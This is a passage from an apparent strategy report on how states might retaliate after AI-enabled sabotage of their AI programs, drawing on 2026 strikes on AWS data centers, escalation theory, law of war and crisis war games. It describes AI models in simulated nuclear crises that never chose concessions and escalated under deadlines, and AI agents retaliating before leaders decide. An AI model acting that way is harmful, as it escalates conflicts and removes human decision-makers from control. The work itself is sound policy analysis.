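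AWS divides each of its regions into zones so that customers can keep running in one zone if another fails. Abuwasel explains in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (2026) that this safeguard failed because the strikes knocked out two of the UAE's three zones at once. Three large UAE banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported outages. So did some firms that did no significant business in the Middle East and had not known their computing passed through it. The Record counts roughly 60 disrupted AWS services.

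AWS's recovery estimates got steadily worse. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that AWS first expected to restore connections in several hours, then said recovery would take at least a day. By March 3, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) was quoting a warning that recovery would be "prolonged". More drone activity disrupted the Bahrain site in late March, and the loss of a second zone in April took the whole Bahrain region offline. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS announced on September 15 that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

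A government that lost data centers to an AI operation could misjudge the damage just as badly in the first few days. France's view that reversible effects don't amount to an armed attack would then be hard to apply, because it may take months to learn whether the damage is reversible.

### Why Iran hit them

*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the IRGC claimed the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Iranian state media added that the American military was using AI systems hosted by AWS, such as Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. News organizations had reported much the same. But no public evidence shows that the American military used these sites, and Iran told Human Rights Watch it was targeting only American bases and facilities.

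Accounts differ on whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran did. AWS said a drone had struck close by. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense institute RUSI, attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike, though it considers the UAE strikes very likely deliberate. Iran's claim is weak evidence because Iran had a reason to take credit for any damage to an American company. It also claimed to have targeted Microsoft facilities, but Microsoft denied that they were hit.

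RUSI's researchers think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. They suggest three other aims, which Iran may have combined. The first is to damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest and threaten companies that drive the American stock market. The second is to warn everyone who supplies American forces. The third is to make ordinary people feel the effects of the war, as they did when they could not use their banking apps. If Iran meant to push down share prices, it failed with Amazon. The company's shares rose by about 3%, and analysts expected its customers to pay for more backup capacity.

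The strikes therefore hit data centers as retaliation, whereas a pivotal act would provoke retaliation by attacking them. A victim state that dares not bomb California or Hangzhou could similarly hit the attacker's data centers in a smaller country. There will be more of these overseas data centers, and they will be larger. American companies, for example, are building a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who expects physical attacks on data centers to become more common as AI grows more important.

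The UAE and Bahrain were also victim states, but their response to losing the data centers is hard to separate from their response to the thousands of other drones and missiles that Iran fired at the Gulf. Much of their response was defensive. The UAE says it intercepted more than 90% of the attacks, and about six months after the strikes it was considering building data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

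### When a data center is a lawful target

Once states are fighting, a separate body of law limits what they may attack, and it binds both sides regardless of who started the war. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies it to the Gulf strikes. Anything that is not a military objective is civilian, and attackers may not target it. To be a military objective, a data center must pass two tests:

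- By its nature, location, use or intended use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
- In the circumstances at the time, destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage.

A data center that runs military AI or processes intelligence for an operation easily passes the first test. A contract between its owner and the armed forces is not enough to pass, because the test depends on what the particular site does. Human Rights Watch similarly says that American ownership doesn't by itself make a company's property a lawful target. Past use is not enough either. If the army now runs a model somewhere else, destroying the data center that trained it would not hinder the army, unless the army planned to use the data center again.

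An attacker must determine beforehand whether a target is lawful, and on the prevailing view it must treat a doubtful object as civilian. Iranian media said that Iran's strikes were meant "to identify" how the data centers supported the enemy. Just Security's lawyers reply that nobody may bomb a building to find out whether it is a lawful target. They think Iran more likely attacked because American forces might have been using the sites. In that case, the legality of the strikes depends partly on how much doubt Iran had. If armed forces were neither using the sites nor almost certain to use them in the future, the strikes were unlawful.

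Lawyers disagree most about data centers that serve both an army and a bank. The military use makes the whole building a military objective. The United States and Israel hold that the attacker then doesn't have to count damage to the civilian servers inside when weighing civilian harm against military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross says that this damage does count, and that the attacker must take feasible precautions to spare those servers, which might mean using a cyber operation against the military data instead of a bomb. Under both views, the attacker must consider foreseeable deaths and injuries, such as those caused by a hospital system failing, but not the inconvenience of losing a banking app.

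The American view could work against the United States, which has more large data centers than any other country. If a victim in Case C was lawfully defending itself and knew which data center was running the attacking AI, then under the American view it could treat the entire building as a target, including the servers of any hospital or bank that rented space there. The victim would have a much weaker argument for bombing the data center where the lab had trained the AI a year earlier.

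An attacker would also have to find the right building. RUSI notes that cloud companies don't publish lists of their clients and can move work between sites with little interruption, so the AI might be running elsewhere by the time missiles arrived. Redundancy also weakens the legal case for a strike. If the same AI could keep running at four other sites, destroying one would bring little military advantage, so less civilian harm would be enough to make the attack unlawful.

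The owners would probably have to bear their own losses. In 1898, during the Spanish-American War, the US Navy cut a British company's telegraph cables to Cuba. A tribunal ruled in 1923 that the United States owed the company nothing, because cutting the cables was a legitimate act of war. Abuwasel expects most claims over the Gulf strikes to fail because of that precedent.

### What the cases can support

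| Attack | What it hit | Was the attacker known? | What the victim did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | A reactor under construction | Yes; Israel announced it the next day | Went to the UN; began a secret weapons program | 12 days to the UN vote; ten years to the threshold of a bomb |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | A secret reactor | Syria knew, but Israel was silent until 2018 | Played it down and cleared the site | About five weeks |
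| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Suspected, never officially confirmed | Replaced the machines; probably hacked Aramco and US banks | About two years after discovery |
| Israeli strikes, June 2025 | Nuclear sites, commanders, scientists | Yes | Fired missiles and drones at Israel | Same day |
| US strikes, June 2025 | Three nuclear sites | Yes | Fired missiles at a US base after giving warning | One day |
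| US and Israeli strikes, February 2026 | Iran's leaders and military | Yes | Attacked Israel, US bases and Gulf states; closed the Strait of Hormuz | Same day; fighting continued in November |
| Amazon data centers, March 2026 | Two sites in the UAE, one in Bahrain | Yes; Iran claimed the strikes | Intercepted further attacks; the UAE considered underground sites | Within days for air defense; months for rebuilding |

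States often showed restraint when an attack was secret or deniable. Syria did not fire back, and after Stuxnet Iran apparently waited two years and then used hackers who claimed other motives. When attackers openly acknowledged their attacks in 2025 and 2026, Iran launched missiles within a day or so. The Osirak raid is an exception, because Israel announced it and Iraq still held back.

The amount of harm may explain how states responded as much as secrecy does. Stuxnet is not known to have killed anyone, and the raid on al-Kibar killed few people if any, while the open attacks on Iran killed its commanders and eventually its leader. Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of harm and secrecy, particularly since Iran was the victim in four of them and had the earlier attacks in mind when it responded to the later ones.

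Iraq, Syria and Iran were also weaker than the states that attacked them, and none had nuclear weapons. Some of their apparent restraint was probably due to a lack of good options. The United States or China would have far more options, so these cases may understate how strongly either would respond. But even a great power might be weaker than an attacker with an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act.

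In Case A, an attacker could try saying nothing, as Israel did with Syria. Silence would hardly work in Case C, because even if one government played down its losses, another might not, and the companies' customers would notice the outage within minutes.

The nuclear cases also suggest that the victim will try to rebuild. Iraq put more effort into its program after the raid and hid it better, and Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet had broken. Syria never rebuilt its reactor, but a civil war began there in 2011. A government would probably find a rebuilt AI program easier to hide than a nuclear one, because chips, unlike a reactor, can be spread across many ordinary buildings.

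## What steps could the response take, from protest to open conflict?

A government can respond to an attack in many ways, from a letter of protest to a missile strike. Strategists call an ordered list of such moves an escalation ladder. The best-known one comes from *On Escalation* (1965), by the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. In 1960 Kahn had written as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable, but two years later the United States and the Soviet Union survived the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to Prospect, this suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step.

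### Kahn's 44 rungs

In The Harvard Crimson's (1965) summary, Kahn's ladder begins with an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously. At rung 44, it reaches "spasm war", in which a country fires everything it has. Six thresholds, which both sides recognize as changes in the kind of conflict, divide the rungs into seven groups. The table condenses the full list in Baloogan Campaign's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*.

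| Rungs | Kahn's name for the group | Examples | Threshold below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis maneuvering | Diplomatic gestures, solemn declarations | None |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Shows of force, legal harassment, minor violence | Somebody "rocks the boat" |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Breaking diplomatic relations, large conventional war, worldwide embargo | People start to believe that nuclear war could happen |
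| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | A few nuclear weapons in a local war | Deliberate nuclear use |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Single strikes meant as warnings | Attacks on the enemy's homeland |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | Large attacks on the enemy's forces | General war |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Destruction of cities | Deliberate attacks on cities |

Kahn used his escalation ladder to generate scenarios and didn't expect governments to climb it one rung at a time. He also compared a crisis to a department store with seven floors, each offering several options.

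Kahn's ladder has too few low rungs for a government that has just lost a data center. More than half of the ladder's rungs involve nuclear weapons, while rung 2 alone covers most political, economic and diplomatic gestures. The order is debatable too. Kahn put a worldwide embargo at rung 20, above a large conventional war at rung 12, because an embargo keeps doing harm for as long as it lasts. A victim that chose an embargo as a mild alternative to force might find that its opponent, like Kahn, saw it as a greater escalation than conventional war.

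### Lines that both sides can see

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that enemies who barely communicate need a limit that stands out from the alternatives if they are to keep a war limited, because each side has to guess which limit the other will observe. Germany and the Western Allies never used poison gas against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War. Using no gas was a simple rule, while allowing some would have left both sides guessing how much, where and against whom.

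The same reasoning explains why an army can retreat to a river without inviting further pressure. The enemy expects it to make a stand there. If the army falls back past the river, nothing marks where it will stop next. Both sides also have a reason to respect an existing limit, even one they dislike, because if they break it they may not find another in time.

In the Korean War, the limits covered places as well as weapons. The United States used no nuclear weapons and did not bomb China, while its enemies did not attack American bases in Japan, according to a later Schelling book quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*.

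After Case B, in which a government's AI destroyed 30,000 chips and caused a blackout that killed 12 people, "no missiles" would be a line of this kind, but "only moderate cyberattacks" would not, because nobody can see where moderate ends. The victim could also copy the attack by destroying about as many chips at one of the attacker's data centers and then stopping. The attacker would probably recognize a matching attack as the end of the exchange. Schelling thought that retaliating far from the original attack makes it harder to show where the new limits are, so striking somewhere else is riskier. If the victim bombed the attacker's data center in a third country, the attacker would have to wonder what else had become a target.

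*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Doing more of the same may not count. For example, American submarines gradually destroyed Japan's merchant shipping in the Second World War, but no single sinking changed the terms of the conflict. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 did more damage than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, but both governments saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase.

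Widening a conflict means taking it to new places or new kinds of targets. If the victim in Case B moved from hacking AI data centers to hacking banks, or from the attacker's territory to an ally's, the attacker would notice the change even if the damage were small.

A side may also be stronger at one level of conflict and not at another. Escalation dominance means that one side can escalate a conflict in ways that hurt its opponent, and the opponent can't do the same in return. The attacker in Case B might win every exchange of cyberattacks because its AI is better at hacking, while the victim might control minerals that the attacker's chipmakers need. Each would then prefer to fight where it is stronger. RAND considers true dominance rare because even weak states usually have some way to escalate, and dominance deters only an enemy who knows it exists.

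*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that states unable to do enough damage through cyberattacks and sabotage may see few other ways to survive against a rival close to decisive superiority. A targeted state with weaker cyber capabilities than its rival might therefore resort to missile strikes sooner than one with equal capabilities.

### The ladder of sabotage

The best-known escalation ladder for AI is in the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or deterrence by threat of sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, list five levels:

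1. Espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages or getting into its employees' phones.
2. Covert sabotage, such as secretly degrading training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Broader hostilities, including attacks on many data centers at once and threats against things unrelated to AI.

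Case A, the secretly spoiled training run, belongs at the second level. Case B belongs at the third if the AI worked through computer networks, although lawyers would call the operation a use of force and probably an armed attack. Case C starts at the fifth level because it hits twelve sites at once. A full pivotal act can hardly start lower, since it has to stop every rival program.

The ladder's five levels cover only moves by the state that wants to stop another's program, not the target government's response. Hendrycks and colleagues think that some secret cyberattacks would cause "minimal diplomatic fallout", and that a state is less likely to misread an attack if both sides have made their readiness to sabotage clear in advance. That is plausible for a spoiled training run but much less so after a blackout has killed 12 people, because the victims' families won't care that the attacker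 had published its ladder.

### The victim's ladder

The victim could sabotage the attacker's AI program in the same five ways, but it also has political and economic options. Few governments have said which they would choose. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, find no clear American commitment to protect private AI labs or to punish attacks on them. They recommend a detailed secret plan and a shorter, vaguer public warning, with sanctions and diplomatic penalties among the responses. They also warn that announcing which AI sites matter most helps enemies choose targets.

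The order of the steps below is rough, and a government could skip any of them.

| Step | A real precedent | Could the victim take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Protest or public accusation | France accuses Iran over cyberattacks, 2026 | Not easily, but it costs little |
| Expelling diplomats | United States and Russia, 2016–17 | Yes, by accepting new ones |
| Indictments | Five Chinese officers, 2014 | With difficulty, if its courts are independent |
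| Going to the Security Council | Russia over the Nord Stream pipelines, 2023 | Yes |
| Sanctions | North Korea after the Sony hack, 2015 | Yes, though many last for years |
| Cutting off chips or minerals | China and the United States, 2024–25 | Yes, but buyers may have found other suppliers |
| Seizing assets | The Dutch government and Nexperia, 2025 | Yes, unless it sells them |
| Demanding the lab's closure | Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia, 1914 | Not without looking weak |
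| Invoking an alliance | NATO, 2001 | Only with the allies' help |
| Speeding up its own AI program | Iran's uranium enrichment, 2021 | Partly; it can't unlearn what it learned |
| Cyber retaliation | The United States against Iranian military computers, 2019 | No, if the damage is permanent |
| Military strikes | Iran against an American base in Qatar, 2025 | No |
| Nuclear signaling | Russia raises its alert level, 2022 | Yes, but the fear may remain |

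An attack can lead to accusations against more than one country. On November 9, 2026, French authorities blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard for cyberattacks the month before. Three days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a Chinese AI model had switched off the refrigerators in 150 French grocery stores. Yin (2026) objected in a Chinese state newspaper article, *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, that Bessent had given no public evidence. Iran was apparently accused of ordering the attacks and China of making the tool. The victims in Case C could similarly blame the lab's home state, the country that hosted its servers and the maker of its chips.

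A state usually answers the expulsion of its diplomats with an expulsion of its own, but it doesn't have to. In December 2016 President Obama expelled 35 Russian diplomats over hacking during the American election. President Putin declined to respond in kind, which gave both sides time to settle the dispute. They didn't, and seven months later, after Congress had voted for new sanctions, he ordered the United States to cut its staff in Russia by 755.

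An indictment lets the victim name individuals and publish evidence without accusing a whole country. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in response. None of the officers has stood trial. In September 2015 the two presidents agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The charges may have helped bring about that agreement, but the United States had also been preparing sanctions.

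A victim that goes to the UN Security Council is more likely to win sympathy than action. After explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea, Russia asked the Council in March 2023 to set up an international inquiry. The proposal needed nine votes and got three, and the other twelve members abstained. Even if a vote fails, the victim learns which states might support it later.

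The sanctions that followed the Sony hack are a particularly useful precedent because the victim was a private company. In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. Obama blamed North Korea but called the attack vandalism, not an act of war. In January 2015 he imposed sanctions on three North Korean organizations and ten officials. A government can also punish a company without punishing its home state. When the United States blacklisted the Israeli spyware firm NSO Group in 2021, it said it was taking no action against Israel. A victim in Case A could likewise punish only the lab.

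Cutting off supplies hurts more, and the other side can often retaliate in kind. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip export controls, China banned exports to it of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Within weeks the two presidents agreed to suspend their countries' newest restrictions for a year. A cut-off would put pressure on the country that launched the AI operation, but the AI would keep running on chips already in place.

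If the attacker's companies own data centers in the victim's country, the victim could seize them and use the chips to replace those it lost. The victim should expect the attacker to retaliate quickly. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order letting it overrule the management of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and Honda had to cut car production for lack of parts. The Dutch suspended the order in November.

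The nearest precedent for demanding the lab's closure is Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia in 1914, which led to the First World War. That June, a young Bosnian Serb whom Serbian officers had helped to arm killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands, which it had written expecting Serbia to refuse. Serbia agreed to dissolve a nationalist society but refused to let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in the criminal investigation, and within days the two countries were at war. A victim state that really wanted the lab closed would allow more time and accept inspectors from a neutral country instead of its own.

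Allies can respond quickly. NATO first invoked its promise of mutual defense on September 12, 2001, one day after the attacks on New York and Washington. Albania, also a member, considered invoking it after blaming Iran for a cyberattack that disrupted its public services in July 2022, but decided against it. Instead, it broke off diplomatic relations and gave Iran's diplomats 24 hours to leave. Kahn put a provocative break in relations at rung 10 of his escalation ladder, just past the point where people start to believe nuclear war could happen. He added that much depends on the circumstances, and Albania's break with Iran did not raise fears of nuclear war.

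Speeding up the victim's own AI program is hard to place on an escalation ladder because it doesn't directly hurt anybody, but it may worry the attacker more than any sanction. In April 2021 an explosion damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, up from 20% and much closer to the roughly 90% used in weapons. The AI equivalent would be to give a surviving lab every chip in the country and tell it to skip its safety tests. An attacker that had acted out of fear of unsafe AI would then have another reason to attack.

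The more severe steps are cyber retaliation, military strikes on the lab or the forces behind it, and nuclear signaling, such as raising the alert level of missiles without firing them.

### Case B, move by move

A real crisis could follow many paths. The scenario below is invented, and both countries in it are major powers. The victim has lost 12 people and, if the chips cost $30,000 each, $900 million worth of chips.

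1. Days 1 to 5. The victim restores power, examines the burned chips and concludes that a foreign government's AI destroyed them. It keeps this to itself. The attacker could end the crisis by calling first, admitting what happened and offering to pay.
2. Day 6. The victim sends a private note with some of its evidence. It demands that the attacker shut down the AI, preserve the logs and pay compensation. The attacker could agree without public embarrassment, and a major power can afford $900 million.
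3. Day 8. The attacker denies everything. The victim could still wait for better evidence.
4. Day 10. The victim makes its accusation public, expels 20 diplomats, indicts four officers and goes to the Security Council. It could stop here, having shown its voters a response. The attacker could let the expulsions pass, as Putin did at first.
5. Day 12. The attacker expels 20 diplomats and vetoes the resolution. The two sides are now even in diplomats, so this is a natural stopping point, but the victim has received nothing for its chips or its dead.
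6. Week 4. The victim seizes a data center that belongs to one of the attacker's companies and contains about 30,000 chips. It also stops selling the attacker minerals for chipmaking. It could offer to treat the chips as compensation and resume the sales.
7. Week 5. The attacker cuts the victim off from its chips and cloud services. Companies in other countries start losing money, and their governments call for a truce. The two sides could suspend their measures together, as the United States and China did in 2025.
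8. Week 8. Talks fail. The victim's hackers wreck the data center that they believe runs the AI, and the victim announces that it has finished. The attacker could accept this as a matching blow.
9. Two days later. The attacker learns that the cyberattack also cut power to a hospital, where three patients died. It doesn't believe that this was an accident, and it fires missiles at the hackers' headquarters. The victim could still hold its fire and demand a ceasefire, but its generals will be asking for permission to shoot back.

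Both leaders can back down most easily before the victim goes public. From move 4 onward they must consider public opinion at home, and from move 7 the dispute also involves foreign companies that neither leader controls. The last threshold that both sides can easily recognize is between hacking and missile strikes. The victim's public may give that distinction little weight, since the attacker killed 12 people without firing a missile.

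A real victim would probably take several of these steps on the same day. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two crisis games with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised a fictional country in a standoff with a nuclear-armed rival. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that more than 60% of the players combined different types of response.

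CSIS designed the games to test whether knowledge of a rival's AI affects such decisions. One group knew how advanced the rival's military AI was and the other did not, but their choices showed no statistically significant difference. With only 29 players, though, the games could have missed a small or moderate effect. The crisis was also about a disputed stretch of sea, and nobody had attacked the players' own AI program.

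### Where the ladder misleads

The two sides may disagree about how far they have escalated. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles to attack an air-defense site because they suited the job, but Serb leaders took the new weapon for a major escalation, as RAND recounts. In the autumn of 1950, China tried to warn that it would enter the Korean War, but so subtly that the United States missed the message, and China didn't realize this.

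Attacks on AI can cause the same confusion because there is no agreed view of how serious they are. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) leaves the question open but suggests the answer will depend on how much the victim's armed forces rely on the AI. The attacker in Case B may believe it burned a company's property. If the victim's air force was secretly using those chips to track aircraft, its generals may believe the attacker has blinded them before an invasion.

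RAND also objects that countries can slide into a worse conflict by accident, whereas climbing a ladder takes effort. It prefers to compare a crisis to crossing the side of a steep ravine, with the worst outcome at the bottom. The hospital deaths in move 9 were an accident of this kind.

Secret moves cause a different problem, because the other side may not recognize them as retaliation. If the victim in Case A quietly spoils one of the attacker's training runs, the attacker may blame bad luck. The victim could privately claim responsibility, but that would give the attacker a confession. Secrecy is therefore more useful for revenge or for slowing a rival down than for bargaining.

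AI could also escalate a conflict faster than leaders can decide on each step. Schelling worried that in a limited nuclear war, 12 hours of confusion about how to make contact might ruin the chance of keeping it limited, and AI agents can do a great deal in that time. If the victim's defensive AI had permission to hit back at intruders, the two countries might go from move 1 to move 8 before either cabinet had met. The players in the CSIS games wanted more surveillance of their rival, but feared that its automated warning system would mistake the extra aircraft and satellites for preparations to attack. CSIS itself is less worried, and expects that no senior leader would leave all the decisions to an algorithm.

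Leaders deciding how to retaliate might ask an AI model for advice. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, the models chose from 30 options adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder, including eight concessions that ranged from a token gesture to complete surrender. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but in 329 turns none of them chose a concession.

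Deadlines seemed to make one of the models, GPT-5.2, much more aggressive. On Payne's scale, which ended at 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's highest score in a typical game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. The games with deadlines also had different plots, so the deadline may not explain all of the change. Payne's program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a harsher one to imitate an accident, and the opponent could not tell that the move was unintended.

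These models are well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026, and a minister can ignore their advice. But an ultimatum that gives a lab's home state 48 hours to close the lab creates this kind of deadline. A government that receives one should be wary of an adviser that can't recommend a concession.

A private lab has no recognized place in the bargaining. Kahn and Schelling were thinking of two governments, each able to make and keep promises. In Case C, the victims would need a promise that the AI will stop and a promise that the lab's home state won't respond to their sanctions. Only the home state can make the second promise, but it may be unable to make the first, because the lab may be the only party that can switch off the AI. The lab and its government also may not trust each other.

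With several victims, the home state would also find it hard to tell which country had taken which action. One country might stop at sanctions while another secretly hacked the lab, and the home state could easily blame the first for both. The lab might even use the same AI to retaliate against the sanctions without its government having decided to, and the victims would then believe the government had escalated.

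## When would the victim turn to military force?

No state had ever answered a rival state's cyberattack with bombs or missiles when Healey wrote *Preventing Cyber Escalation in Ukraine and After* (2022). The nearest exception was in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas, a non-state group, was using for hacking. But the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend.

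Cyberattacks don't even seem to provoke many other cyberattacks. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined cyber operations from 2000 to 2016 for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and found that attacks neither led to more attacks nor deterred them. But few of those attacks were meant to achieve a dramatic, decisive result, as a pivotal act would be. The record is therefore reassuring mainly about the kinds of attack states have already tried.

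### What surveys and war games suggest

In an experiment published in 2019, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked about 1,000 Americans how their country should respond to an attack on one of its power plants. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) describes the design, which had nine versions of the story. The attackers used hacking, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon, and caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. The researchers could compare the answers to see whether people cared only about the damage or also about the weapon.

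People were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack that did the same harm. *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) reports that many would not support even digital retaliation for a cyberattack as damaging as an air strike. A common fear was that the United States would suffer more than its enemies in a long exchange because it depends more on the internet.

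Economic damage can also increase public demand for retaliation. In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) asked Americans about hypothetical cyberattacks with different features. Respondents generally favored retaliation in kind, but they wanted harsher retaliation as the harm grew. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) reports that they thought billions of dollars of damage deserved about the same response as several deaths. The attacker's reasons mattered less than the attack itself. Nine disabled data centers could easily cost billions, so the public in Case C might want a severe response even if nobody had died, and would probably give little weight to the attacker's explanation that it was saving humanity.

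Hedgecock and Sukin offer a third view in *Responding to uncertainty*. Drawing on another survey experiment, they argue that support for retaliation depends chiefly on how certain the victim is about the culprit and how long it takes to find out. If they are right, Case B is more dangerous when investigators identify the culprit in five days than when they need a year.

In the largest of these experiments, Jensen and Valeriano surveyed about 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel for the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019). Respondents advised a fictional country, Green, in a crisis with its rival, Purple. Both countries had nuclear weapons, and they had a territorial dispute and a history of recent crises, which in real life make escalation more likely. The researchers varied whether the crisis involved a cyber incident and whether respondents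 could choose cyber responses.

| Respondents | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% |

Of the 2,993 people in the final sample, only 311 wanted to escalate. A cyber incident at the start made no clear difference to that number, but having cyber options affected what some people chose. Americans picked a show of military force 110 times when they had no cyber options and 66 times when they had them. Jensen and Valeriano concluded that hacking offers leaders a way to respond without using soldiers. The few Israelis who escalated were an exception, choosing limited military strikes more often than expected when they had cyber options.

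A tabletop version of the crisis had 400 participants, mostly students and members of the military. Only 20 wanted to escalate at first. Of the 200 people without cyber options, 89 chose responses that scored above average for aggressiveness, compared with 59 of the 200 who had cyber options.

This result is worrying for Case C. An AI that can disable nine data centers may also be inside the networks that the victim's own hackers use, so the victim may not dare to rely on those hackers. It would then lack the option that seems to have made these participants' responses milder.

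Officials may not see hacking as a milder option than bombing. The Atlantic Council brief describes Schneider's analysis of war games that American officials played between 2011 and 2016. The officials used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes had begun, and worried that using them would make nuclear war more likely. So they were reluctant to escalate, but some seem to have considered hacking more dangerous than bombing.

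A leader who does choose to hack back may need only a minor attack to satisfy the public. *Cyber conflict & domestic audience costs* (2026) reports that people accept even brief, inconsequential cyberattacks as carrying out a threat to use force. The government in Case A could therefore look tough enough at home by spoiling a training run in return, if it was willing to admit doing so.

These studies are better evidence about minor attacks than about a pivotal act. No participant had just lost a national AI program or had reason to think the loss was permanent. Survey respondents also don't have generals telling them that next month will be too late to act.

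### Whether the usual restraint would hold

Whether past restraint would carry over depends partly on what caused it. Erica and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation. Getting into an important network takes a long time, so leaders may be unable to attack a particular target when they want to. The effects are usually limited and hard to predict. Secrecy and deniability give both sides time to calm down. Hackers also hesitate to do visible damage to a network they are spying on because they would lose access to it.

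Several of these limits would be weaker or absent in a pivotal act. Sulmeyer (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that attackers have rarely achieved broad, lasting effects, partly because they couldn't assemble enough experts. An AI that can run thousands of copies of a skilled hacker doesn't have that problem. An attacker that expects to end all rival programs at once also has little reason to save its access for later. The attacker might still be able to deny responsibility, but that would do less to calm a victim that expected another attack.

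The Lonergans make an exception for operations that accidentally affect conventional or nuclear forces, because armed forces depend on the same digital systems as everyone else. That exception could easily cover an attack on a data center that also runs military software.

Schneider (2019), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, places cyber operations with purely virtual effects low on the escalation ladder, near sanctions and diplomacy, but considers it uncertain where operations with violent or strategic effects belong. Of the three invented cases, the spoiled training run in Case A belongs near the bottom. The 12 deaths in Case B and the loss of nine sites in Case C belong in the uncertain group, where there is almost no experience to draw on.

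Whether the victim turned to force would also depend on when the operation happened. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that hacking relieves pressure in calm periods by giving leaders a nonlethal way to act, but becomes dangerous in an acute crisis, when misperception and mistakes are more likely. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) similarly warns of new ways a crisis between the United States and China could turn into conventional war. If Case C happened during a standoff over Taiwan, the victim might take it for the first step of an invasion.

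CSIS's *Red Kraken* was a game about a crisis of this kind. On July 21, 2026, members of two US House committees played the American government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. In the scenario, set in the summer of 2027, the Chinese navy was effectively quarantining Taiwan, and American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on US transport.

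Both sides divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI, such as logistics software. A side won a target in a move if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. The American players spread their defenses widely, while the AI concentrated its attacks. It disrupted West Coast ports for roughly three to five days, attacked the software that connects shippers and carriers, and finally corrupted the data used to schedule cargo.

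The game did not test whether cyberattacks provoke military force, because the American players could only defend. It does illustrate how hard the decision to use force would be. CSIS points out that leaders would be trying to determine whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already starting one, and that the delay would help Beijing. The AI also kept moving to whatever the Americans had left undefended, and a pivotal act would have to do the same on a much larger scale.

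### Punishment and prevention

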